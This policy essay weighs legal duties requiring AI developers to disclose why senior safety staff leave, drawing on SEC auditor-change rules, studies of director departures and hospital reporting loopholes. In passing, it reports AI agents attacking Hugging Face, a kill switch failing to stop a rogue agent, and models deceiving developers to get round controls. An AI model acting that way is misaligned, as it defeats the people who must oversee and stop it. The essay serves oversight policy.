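# Designing exit-disclosure duties for safety staff who leave AI developers

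## What an exit-disclosure duty is and why it is discussed for AI developers

An exit-disclosure duty is a legal duty to record, for a regulator or the public, the circumstances in which a particular person left a company. In artificial intelligence, it would cover the departures of senior safety staff from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study whether models reliably pursue the aims their developers intended ("alignment"), and advise on whether a model is fit for release.

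This work gives them knowledge that few outsiders have. When one of them leaves, outsiders learn only what that person and the company choose to say, and sometimes both stay silent. Outsiders may then be unable to tell a resignation over an ignored test result from one for a better-paid job. Those who do speak may keep to generalities out of tact or caution, or because a contract forbids them to say more, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024.

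Financial regulators have long dealt with a similar problem, the unexplained departure of a company's auditor. Discussions of an exit-disclosure duty for AI developers usually start with the form those regulators devised.

### The auditor-change filing

A company listed on a US stock exchange must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts and publish an opinion on them. If the auditor leaves, investors want to know whether the two disagreed about the accounts. The company must therefore report the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, specifies the required content in Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of its disclosure rules. Anyone can read these forms on the SEC's website, according to an SEC investor bulletin.

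The company has four business days from the change. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a guide by the commission's staff, lists what it must put in the form:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was discharged, with one of these stated specifically;
- the date;
- whether the board of directors or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision;
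- whether the auditor's reports for the last two fiscal years contained an adverse opinion, a refusal to give an opinion, or a qualification, including doubt that the company could stay in business;
- any disagreement with the auditor during the two most recent years and up to the departure, with its subject;
- any "reportable event", a defined class of warning signs that includes a material weakness in the company's financial controls.

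A dispute counts as a "disagreement" if the auditor would have had to mention it in the audit report had the company not resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction. The company must report these disputes whether or not it settled them. Otherwise, it could concede on the last day and then truthfully report that nothing was in dispute. A checklist from the law firm Cooley describes the term as covering unresolved differences, which is narrower than the staff manual's definition.

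When an auditor leaves, Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* tells companies to write "resigned", "dismissed" or "declined to stand for reelection" and to avoid phrases like "parted ways". If there were no disagreements, the company has to say so explicitly, and a filing that omits this is defective.

The company then sends its disclosures to the former auditor and requests a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with them. The company files that letter as an exhibit, so the public can read both accounts. If the letter is not ready in time, the company can file it by amendment, within ten business days according to the guide *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*. An auditor can decline to write the letter, but the company must then disclose the refusal. If the company later changes its disclosures, it needs a new letter that addresses the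 revised text.

If a company does not report a change of auditor on time, the former audit firm must itself tell the SEC's chief accountant, under a rule that the SEC summarises in its paperwork on auditor notices. The original proposal was broader and would have had every departing auditor write to the commission directly. In a March 1988 letter to the American accountants' institute, an SEC official discussed that proposal (SEC, 1988). He thought it most useful where the company had failed to file or the auditor's letter was missing, and wanted to avoid "numerous uninformative notices". Anyone drafting a duty for AI companies will also have to worry about uninformative notices, because the number of possible leavers is far larger.

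The rule does not generally require a company to say why its auditor changed, and none of the items in the staff manual requires it. The official wording is not entirely consistent. One staff answer (SEC, 2008) described the auditor's letter as responding to the company's statements "concerning the reasons for the change", and another (SEC, 2017) told companies to disclose the cause when the audit regulator had revoked the auditor's registration. Outside such cases, a company that reports a dismissal with no disagreements and no warning signs does not have to explain it. Hossain, Mitra and Rezaee (2014), in *Voluntary disclosure of reasons for auditor changes and the capital market reaction*, therefore treated giving the reason as voluntary, and found that managers were more likely to give it when it was benign. The accounting firm Grant Thornton wanted this changed and asked a US Treasury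 committee for comprehensive disclosure of why companies switch auditors, as Accountancy Age's *Levitt committee mulls audit choice changes in US* (2008) reported.

Investors learn less from the current form than its careful procedure would suggest. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens, whose abstract appears in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, regard an auditor's resignation as a clear signal of accounting problems or heightened audit risk, but note that companies label the vast majority of changes as dismissals, which are harder to interpret. Notre Dame's *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* reports that in some 1,400 dismissals the two researchers studied, companies' disclosures did not help predict which companies would later have to correct their accounts. The filings have other uses, and a regulator who can call the auditor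 is better placed than an investor reading a website. Still, a legislator who copied Item 4.01 word for word would be adopting a form with a poor record as a warning.

### Three documents that could carry the idea over

For AI developers, the auditor model could involve up to three documents. The *company filing* is the employer's account of the departure. The *leaver's statement* is the departing person's account, made to the regulator. The *company reply* is the employer's required answer to that statement.

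Item 4.01 uses the first of these and a limited version of the second. The auditor responds to the company's text by stating whether it agrees, so the company decides what the exchange is about. A duty for AI developers could keep this order, with the departing employee correcting the company's account, or reverse it, so that the company has to answer the employee's specific claims. In the reversed order, the company's answers would stay on file, where later evidence could contradict them.

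Each document also has its own uses and drawbacks. A company filing gives a regulator dates and numbers even when the leaver wants no part in the process. The regulator could see that five people had left one testing team in a quarter, even if none of them said anything. But the company writes the filing, and it has the most to lose from a candid account. A leaver's statement can contain what the company would have left out, but the leaver has to be willing to write it and may be thinking about future employers and legal bills. A regulator who receives only an accusation also has little to check it against. The company's reply provides a second account, but it turns some departures into formal disputes that neither side wanted.

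Whichever documents a law requires, it also has to name the covered roles (the jobs the duty applies to) and the triggers (the events that start the duty, such as a resignation, a dismissal or a removal from the role).

### Departures from 2024 to 2026

The public record of safety departures consists mostly of posts on social media and newspaper essays.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on keeping future, highly capable systems aligned with human interests. Rai (2026) recounts in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Leike said he had been disagreeing with the leadership over the company's priorities, and that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to products. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other head, left around the same time, though Rai warns against reading his exit as a resignation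 over safety alone. OpenAI then disbanded the team and said it would redistribute the work. Leike's public criticism was unusually direct, but it did not include a record of which decisions he had contested inside the company, when, and what answer he got.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at two companies left within about a week of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and objected in a New York Times essay to advertising in ChatGPT, while Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with an open letter. Hitzig's case is awkward for a drafter because she objected to a business model and its effect on users, and whether a safety filing should cover that depends on how widely the law defines safety. Her essay gave only her side and could not show how OpenAI had weighed her objection internally.

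A larger cluster followed in September, days after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic. Joe Benton wrote on 11 September that he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and was moving to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems. According to Rai, he accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" and said that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wanted companies to disclose incidents and near-misses and to submit to independent assessment. Rai's report does not establish whether he had raised any of this with Anthropic's management, or whether a particular event there had prompted him to leave.

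Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team three weeks earlier, also to join METR. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the hypothetical point at which machines outperform people at most tasks.) The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years". He also said he had enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two days later his colleague Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports his warning that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) adds that he called on companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate, and that he planned to help more people work on catastrophic risk. Both men explained why the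 field alarmed them, but neither is reported to have identified a decision at Google DeepMind that he had opposed.

David Robinson, OpenAI's Safety Transparency Lead, left the company after more than three years, and his departure became public around the start of October. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic, which argues that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge. He cited the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. Robinson thought he ought to have stayed and fought for change, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. The article does not include OpenAI's account of his departure, so it is unclear whether the company disputes his version or what it did with his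 objections while he worked there.

Item 4.01's central question, whether there was a disagreement, gives uneven results in these cases. Leike would have had a disagreement to report, and so would Robinson, by his own account. Engels might have honestly answered "none", since his stated objection was to the pace of the whole industry, and a regulator reading that answer would have learned nothing he wanted people to know. Benton's and Chughtai's public statements don't make clear whether they would have had a disagreement to report.

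The posts also leave gaps. Benton and Engels waited two and three weeks before saying anything, compared with the four business days allowed for disclosing an auditor change. The list omits people who left the same teams quietly, and those who spoke are not a reliable guide to the rest. Internal objections can also surface late and by accident. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. An exit filing might have brought such warnings to a regulator sooner, but only if an employee who gave one had left, held a covered role and been willing to put it in writing.

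### Where the comparison with auditors fails

Auditors are supposed to be outsiders, and according to the SEC manual, the commission's independence rules restrict their financial, employment and business ties to clients. The commission considers, among other things, whether a relationship would have auditors checking their own work or acting as the client's employees. A safety researcher is an employee, may own shares in the company, and often tests safeguards that close colleagues built. Even an honest researcher has personal stakes when leaving, perhaps in unvested shares, a grievance or a new job, so a regulator cannot give their statement the same standing as a letter from an independent firm.

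I think the deeper problem is the missing opinion.

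## Deciding what the filing is for: how much a departure reveals

A legislature that copies the structure of the auditor rule still has to decide what the filing is for. It might want to prompt an inspection, inform the company's board, warn the public or investors, deter the company from pushing people out, or build a record of patterns. Each purpose requires different information, so a filing that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

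### What each purpose requires

A regulator deciding whether to send inspectors needs details they can check: which model, which test or decision, roughly when, and where the documents are. Two of the 2024 departures covered in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* differ in this respect. Jan Leike complained that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. An inspector could check that against the allocation records. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. That may be the more serious judgement, but it gives an inspector nothing specific to check.

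Directors need less detail about the model and more about the chain of command: who objected, which executive heard the objection, what that executive decided, and whether anyone considered telling the board. A filing for this purpose can stay inside the company. Boards have trouble getting such information. During the investigation that followed the OpenAI board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees had no way to give investigators information in confidence, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites.

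Members of the public and investors cannot call the departing employee or demand the test logs, so a filing meant for them has to make sense on its own. Someone has to check it before publication if they are to rely on it. It also has to leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker, even though an inspector may want exactly those details.

To deter push-outs, the filing needs the company's reason for the departure, in writing and with a date. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Korbak's account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, gave no details, and "nothing was put in writing". OpenAI maintains that the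 three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns, but Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that it did not publicly explain what they had done. A manager who must record a reason at the time, knowing that emails may later contradict it, has more cause to hesitate over an improper dismissal. This could work even if nobody reads most of the filings, as long as a regulator or court can retrieve them in a dispute.

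A record of patterns needs routine information about every covered person who leaves, including those with no complaint: their role, team, departure date, and whether they resigned or were dismissed. It also needs headcounts, since five exits from a team of six mean something different from five exits from a team of sixty. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* covered the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Including the three in 2026, OpenAI has reportedly dismissed at least five researchers on grounds connected with confidential information. The company may be enforcing a strict rule, or it may be using the rule as a pretext. To judge which, a regulator would need records from outside the safety teams, so that it could compare how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff.

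### A worked example

How far should a departure change a regulator's mind? The numbers below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not data from AI companies.

Suppose we observe frontier developers for a combined 1,000 quarters, and in 100 of them the company has a serious safety problem it has not disclosed. A senior safety employee leaves in 20 of those 100 quarters and in 90 of the other 900, so a departure is twice as likely when there is a problem. The departing employee puts a specific disagreement on record in 8 of the 100 quarters with a problem and 9 of the 900 without one, so a recorded disagreement is eight times as likely when there is a problem.

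| What the regulator knows | Troubled quarters (of 100) | Sound quarters (of 900) | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A senior safety employee left | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| The leaver recorded a specific disagreement | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| The leaver recorded no specific disagreement | 12 | 81 | 13% |

Multiplying odds gives the same answers. The regulator starts at odds of 1 to 9. A bare departure doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. A specific disagreement multiplies the starting odds by eight, to 8 to 9, or about 47%. Statisticians call the multiplier a *likelihood ratio*. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the problem exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the problem does not exist.

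If every filing uses the same boilerplate whatever happened, the wording has a likelihood ratio of one, and the estimate of a reader relying only on the wording stays at 10%. The departure itself would still justify an estimate of 18%, but the reader could have learned of it from a LinkedIn profile.

Even when a filing reports a specific disagreement, a serious problem is slightly less likely than not. In this example, nine of the 17 inspections prompted by such filings would find nothing serious. An inspectorate can accept that rate, but a newspaper reader who took each filing as proof of wrongdoing would be wrong more often than right. A regulator that acted only on specific disagreements would also miss 92 of the 100 troubled quarters, so it could not assume that a filing without one meant there was no serious problem.

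Whether an 18% chance of a problem justifies an inspection depends on how much catching the problem early is worth. If it is worth five times the cost of an inspection, the break-even chance is 20%, and a departure alone falls just short. If it is worth twenty times the cost, the break-even chance is 5%, and the regulator should be inspecting every developer anyway. Departures would then only help it decide which to inspect first.

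A regulator can multiply the odds by the full ratio for each further exit only if the decisions to leave are independent. If they are, five departures with a ratio of two apiece would take the odds to 32 to 9, or 78%. But colleagues often leave together because a rival has hired the group or a popular manager has quit, so without some information about reasons, a regulator can easily overestimate what a cluster of exits means.

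### What directors' departures have predicted

Research on company directors gives a rough check on the assumed ratio of two. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) covers independent directors (board members with no other ties to the company) at 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010. In that time, 7,154 of their directorships ended in a departure. Most departures were expected, and passing the age of 69 roughly tripled a director's annual likelihood of leaving.

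The researchers therefore built a statistical model to predict who would leave, based on facts such as age, other jobs and attendance. One version also included the company's performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had put the director's chance of staying another year above 75%. About 30% of departures qualified. They then looked for four kinds of bad event in the following twelve months: a correction of the accounts because of irregularities, a shareholder fraud lawsuit, a takeover that investors received badly, and an extreme monthly fall in the share price.

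Departures in general predicted none of these events, and surprise departures predicted them only modestly. At least one bad event occurred in 18.8% of company-years, and a surprise departure raised that probability by 3.1 or 3.3 percentage points, depending on the version of the model. The probability of an accounting correction rose by about a quarter from a base rate of 1.57%, and that of a lawsuit by slightly less than a quarter from 3.78%. Fahlenbrach and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2017.

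A rise from 18.8% to about 22% implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2. With that ratio instead of two, a departure in the worked example would raise the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 12%, and only if the regulator could already tell a surprising exit from a routine one. Safety researchers' departures may be more informative than directors', since researchers see the work daily and directors meet perhaps a dozen times a year. They may also be less informative, because other AI companies and research groups are eager to hire safety researchers, who have many reasons to move that are unrelated to a hidden problem.

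A surprise departure might also have caused the trouble, by weakening the board. To test this, the researchers looked at 124 directors who had died, since a death removes a director without reflecting what that director knew. They found no general rise in bad events after these deaths, and concluded that directors who choose to leave tend to do so because they see trouble coming. However, they could not rule out that losing a director contributed to extreme share-price falls. If safety staff behave similarly, a company that persuaded a worried researcher to stay would improve its departure record without fixing the problem.

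The directors' explanations added little. In the smaller sample that Fahlenbrach and colleagues used to study announcements, only two of the surprise leavers cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. Share prices fell by 0.4% to 0.7% around the surprise announcements, yet these companies continued to do worse than others for a year, so investors had picked up only part of the signal. These results are discouraging for a duty meant to warn investors, but somewhat less so for one meant to inform a regulator, which can ask about an odd exit.

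In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) collected 52 announcements of outside directors' resignations from press reports between 1990 and 2003. They compared these with 52 randomly chosen companies where a director had left without a press announcement. Half the announcements cited other commitments, health or family. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26 as conflicts, most often with uncooperative management, though seven of those gave no reason.

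When a company announced that a director had left over a conflict, its share price fell by an average of 3.10% over the few days around the announcement. There was no significant change when the director was said to have left because they were too busy. Companies with conflict exits had already seen sales and operating income decline, and showed signs of having inflated their reported profits. They later replaced top managers more often. All seven companies in the study that soon left the stock exchange had had a conflict exit. Two of them had gone bankrupt, though two others had been taken over.

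So an exit with a stated conflict looks more informative than one without, as the worked example assumes, but the announcements studied were not a random sample, which weakens the result. Newspapers follow larger companies more closely, and public exits never exceeded 7.55% of the director departures counted in any year. Requirements for financial data then cut the sample from 290 directors to 69. These directors had also chosen to speak, presumably because they felt sure they were right or had a reputation to protect. Requiring every leaver to answer would also bring in weaker complaints, and the average disagreement on file would probably predict less than the ones that reached the press.

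The surprise-departure findings also have weaknesses. The model infers which exits were surprising, so it may count a director's exit because of an undisclosed illness as a warning. Some of the lawsuits' allegations may have had no merit. Neither study can provide a figure for AI developers, but together they suggest that a drafter should expect to learn little from the fact of a departure alone and should focus on obtaining specifics.

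### When whistleblowers speak

Specific details in a filing are useful only if they arrive in time. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They completed 58 fields for each case using press interviews, news reports and academic sources. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Where the sources left a gap, the study gives a range or a minimum.

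At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45. At least 67% gave their first warning within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77% spoke while they still worked for the organisation. Half gave their first warning to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their last warning.

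On this evidence, a regulator that waits for people to leave will hear from many of them late. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and where the researchers could date its end, it had typically lasted about three years. An exit question could still help in the cases that began internally. If leavers must state what they raised, with whom and when, the regulator learns of a warning the company may have had for months.

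Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only 30 cases, all famous ones in which the whistleblower succeeded. Their sample omits people who noticed a problem and left in silence, the group an exit duty would target, so it cannot show how many of them would have answered a direct question. They might have feared retaliation, which between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the study suffered. A legal duty to answer might help, since leavers would no longer have to volunteer an accusation, but it would do little for someone worried about their reputation with the next employer.

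### Would other channels catch the same problems sooner?

Opponents of the duty can make a good case from this evidence. Incident reports follow an actual event and don't require anyone to resign. Whistleblower channels are open to current employees, and most of the people in the 30 cases spoke while still employed. Outside evaluators can test the model directly instead of interpreting a researcher's departure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recommends all three and explains what each can contribute.

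The summer of 2026 seems to support the opponents' case. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in August, weeks before the autumn's departures. Regulators also have limited time to read filings. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to only 47 whistleblowers, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. Exit forms, most of them with nothing to report, could distract staff from better leads.

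Each alternative, however, can miss disagreements over safety that are worth recording. Bommasani and colleagues describe incident reporting, which they call adverse event reporting, as a way to monitor a model's effects after release. A dispute over skipping a test before release might never meet the definition of an incident, even if the researcher who lost the argument resigned over it. Whistleblower channels usually deal with wrongdoing, and a company may break no law by giving its safety team less computing power than it promised, so an employee who objects may have no violation to report.

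Where no law guarantees outside evaluators access, they depend on the company for it and on employees who will explain what they find. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, fears the company will use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's reply that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working with them. OpenAI may well keep that promise, but evaluators who lose their main contact need to know why, and a dated statement of the company's reason would give them and the regulator something to follow up.

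The complaint about paperwork is weaker if the duty covers only senior safety staff at a few developers, because there would be far fewer filings than the tips the SEC receives each year. The objection about timing is harder to answer. A legislature that could fund only one new source of information should probably choose evaluation with guaranteed access, because it can reveal a problem that no employee has noticed or is willing to discuss. Exit filings make more sense as a cheap check on the other sources. For example, a regulator could compare a departing employee's account of an ignored warning with the incident reports the company filed in the same months.

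## Choosing whose departures count and what triggers a filing

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His resignation probably drew more attention than any other departure from an AI company that year.

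A duty limited to safety staff would not have covered Coxon, who did not work on safety. Financial Express (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes him as a specialist in training new models on massive amounts of data. In the post that Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces, he called his work "pretraining research". Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it acquires most of its general knowledge.

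Legislators can define which roles the disclosure duty covers by listing posts, by describing a function, or by setting a level of seniority or pay. Each definition would cover a different group of people, and companies could evade each in a different way.

### Posts, functions and pay

A list of named posts might include the head of alignment research, the head of dangerous-capability testing and the executive who approves releases. UK financial regulators use a list of this kind for senior jobs in banks and insurers. Its main advantage is that the company, the post-holder and the regulator all know from the first day whom the duty covers. But AI companies have no standard set of posts, and they reorganise often. A legislator writing a list in early 2024 would have included the heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded that May, and probably would not have thought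 of David Robinson's post, "Safety Transparency Lead". The list would therefore have to describe responsibilities instead of job titles, and require each developer to tell the regulator who holds them.

California already has a test based on job function. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives special whistleblower protection to a "covered employee", which Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities or builds the systems that monitor them.

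It leaves out many others, including contractors and outside advisers, who are not employees. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the protection as covering California-based employees, which would exclude staff abroad. That matters for a company like Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The term "critical safety incident" is also narrow. In Kodama and Chen's summary, it covers deaths or injuries from loss of control or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), catastrophic risks that materialise, and models that deceive their developers to get round controls. A researcher who studies how chatbots affect users' mental health would probably not qualify, and neither would Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over advertising. Robinson's case is debatable, because a person who explains safety work to the public may have no responsibility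 for managing the risk.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who is eligible for its protections. This does limited harm to whistleblowers, because excluded employees can still rely on California's general law when they report a suspected legal violation. An exit-disclosure duty would have no such fallback. If a company decided that a departing researcher was outside the definition, it would file nothing, and the regulator would not know about the decision and so could not question it.

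A drafter who borrows the SB 53 wording should require each developer to keep a register of covered people, send it to the regulator every quarter and notify everyone on it. Companies should find this fairly easy, because SB 53 already requires them to give covered employees clear notice of their rights, so they must already work out who those employees are. People who think they were wrongly left off the register could then object while they still work there.

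A seniority or pay threshold is the easiest to administer, since a payroll department can apply it without knowing anything about AI. However, pay reflects a person's value to the company, which may have little to do with what they know about its risks. A threshold would cover a vice-president for sales and miss the junior evaluator who ran the worrying test. A pay threshold would also have to count shares and bonuses, or a company could avoid it by lowering salaries and paying more in stock. A threshold is more useful for narrowing a test based on job function that covers too many people, for example by limiting it to those who lead a project or sign a risk assessment.

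### Applying the definitions to Coxon

A list of senior safety posts would not have included Coxon. The SB 53 wording would probably not have covered him either, unless he did some risk work alongside his training work. A seniority threshold is harder to apply to him because news reports give neither his grade nor his pay. He was 27 and had joined Anthropic earlier that year, so an executive-level threshold would have missed him. A pay threshold low enough to cover him would probably also cover much of the research staff.

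The legislature could extend the function test to everyone who trains frontier models. The test would then cover Coxon, but also many engineers who leave for ordinary reasons. A filing about Coxon would probably have added little, because he gave his reasons in public at once and they contained little for an inspector to check. He objected to the race between companies, and in the thread that Financial Express quotes, he said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but felt they had to get there first.

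A more worrying case would be a colleague of Coxon's who watches a training run go ahead without an agreed safeguard, then resigns and tells nobody. The law could let anyone who has worked on a frontier model make a voluntary leaver's statement, while requiring company filings only for covered roles. It could also extend coverage to anyone, in any department, who contributed to a formal risk assessment in the previous twelve months. Neither addition would require a filing for every engineer who changes jobs.

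Press coverage of Coxon also shows why the statute should avoid the phrase "safety researcher". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* says he specialised in pretraining but groups his exit with those of "safety-focused researchers". In everyday use, the phrase can mean someone who works on safety or someone who worries about it. A company can check its records to see who works on safety, but it can't reliably tell who worries about it.

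A filing duty triggered by departure misses the concerns of staff who stay, however covered roles are defined. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. Any sensible definition would cover him, but he stayed at Anthropic, so nothing would have triggered a filing. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a year without filings as a sign that senior safety staff are content.

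### How hospitals got round a 30-day limit

The best evidence on how organisations avoid a duty of this kind comes from American hospitals. A doctor needs a hospital's permission, known as clinical privileges, to treat patients there. Since 1990, hospitals have had to report certain restrictions on those privileges to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that other hospitals must check before they take on a doctor. NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* sets out two main triggers:

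- the hospital restricts or suspends privileges for more than 30 days because of the doctor's competence or conduct;
- the doctor gives up privileges while under investigation, or in return for the hospital not investigating.

Congress included surrenders because it expected hospitals and doctors to strike "plea bargains" that served both of them and put later patients at risk.

Hospitals filed far fewer reports than expected. The US Public Health Service had predicted about 5,000 a year, and the American Medical Association about 10,000. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (Levine and Wolfe, 2009), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found an average of 650 a year over the first 17 years. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals, or 49%, had never reported a single doctor. After 33 years the share was still about 45%, according to government figures cited in the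 Pulitzer Center's *She Felt ‘Like a Human Septic Tank.’* (2023). *Hospital peer review and the National Practitioner Data Bank* (Baldwin, Hart and colleagues, 1999) followed 4,743 hospitals from 1991 to 1995 and found that only 34.2% reported anyone during that period. The share reporting in a given year fell from 11.6% to 10.0%.

Some of these hospitals may have had nothing to report, since a small one has few doctors and can go years without a serious case. Singh's *National Practitioner Data Bank* links reporting to a hospital's size and location. Still, the 11,221 reports filed by the end of 2007 average 1.9 per hospital. If each report had been equally likely to come from any hospital, about 15% of hospitals would have filed none, compared with the actual 49%. Differences in size must explain part of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, because Baldwin and colleagues found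 that major teaching hospitals had only about half the odds of reporting that other hospitals had, after adjusting for other factors.

There is also direct evidence that hospitals avoid reporting, though it is more modest than the totals might suggest. Neighbor, Baldwin and colleagues (1997), in *Rural hospitals' experience with the National Practitioner Data Bank*, surveyed 149 administrators, and 20% described changes that could reduce the number of reports. According to Levine and Wolfe, some 13% of hospitals had increased their monitoring of doctors, 12% had required extra training instead of restricting privileges, 7% had more doctors resign or give up privileges voluntarily, and 5% had imposed more suspensions shorter than 31 days, the best-known way to avoid a report. That last figure may be too low, since administrators had little reason to admit the practice. But some of the extra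 monitoring and training may have been the right response to a minor problem.

Two Oklahoma hospitals avoided reporting the same obstetrician. In 2004, Seminole Medical Center suspended the doctor's privileges and opened an investigation. The administrator later wrote to the doctor that the hospital had resolved matters "within a 30-day timeframe" and so had nothing to report, according to the Pulitzer Center. At the other hospital, the medical director reviewed the doctor's operations in what he called an "informal investigation". The doctor then "voluntarily" gave up one type of surgery, and neither step had to be reported under the rule.

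Robert Oshel, who worked at the Data Bank for 15 years, told reporters about 29-day punishments, according to *Physicians with bad records can still practice, investigation finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. He also said that hospital staff warn doctors to resign before an investigation starts, and that this "happens a lot". A member of a state medical board told Levine and Wolfe that hospitals were giving doctors leaves of absence instead of suspending them.

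Hospitals risked little by breaking the rule. The main sanction was a three-year loss of legal immunity for their internal reviews of doctors. It applied only to a pattern of violations, and as of November 2008 the government had never imposed it. Levine and Wolfe cite a study of state penalties by Susan Scheutzow, which found that over five years, hospitals in states with strong penalties for failing to report were 40% more likely to have reported someone than hospitals in states with none. States that choose strong penalties may differ in other ways, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference, but a drafter would be unwise to leave them out.

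### Triggers and the ways round them

An AI company has similar options to a hospital and more freedom to use them, because it can change job titles and contracts whenever it likes. The table lists each candidate trigger with what is probably the easiest way to avoid it and wording that would close that loophole.

| Trigger | Cheapest way to avoid it | Wording that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Keep the leaver on a token adviser contract, so that nobody has formally left | The duty starts when the person stops doing the covered work, whatever contract continues |
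| Dismissal | Put the person on paid leave and end the contract once attention has faded | The duty starts on the day the person receives notice or loses access to work systems, whichever comes first |
| Non-renewal | Staff the team with contractors whose terms simply run out | The duty covers anyone who does the work, including through an agency, and expiry counts as a departure |
| Transfer out of the role | Give the person a new title, or post them to an affiliate | The duty starts when the person loses the listed responsibilities, and affiliates count as part of the developer |
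| Dissolution of a team | Move people out one at a time and keep the team's name | The company files once a team has lost half its staff within twelve months, and states who took over the work |
| Long leave | Split the leave into spells just under the limit | The company adds up all leave it asked for within twelve months |

Most of this wording follows a principle in the Data Bank's current guidance, which requires a hospital to report an action that meets the criteria, regardless of "the name affixed to the action". The guidance also treats an investigation as starting with the first inquiry into a particular doctor, even if the hospital's bylaws define the word more narrowly. For an AI developer, the equivalent question is whether the person still has the authority, information and duties that made the role worth covering. An evaluator who keeps the title but can no longer see test results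 has left the role for a regulator's purposes.

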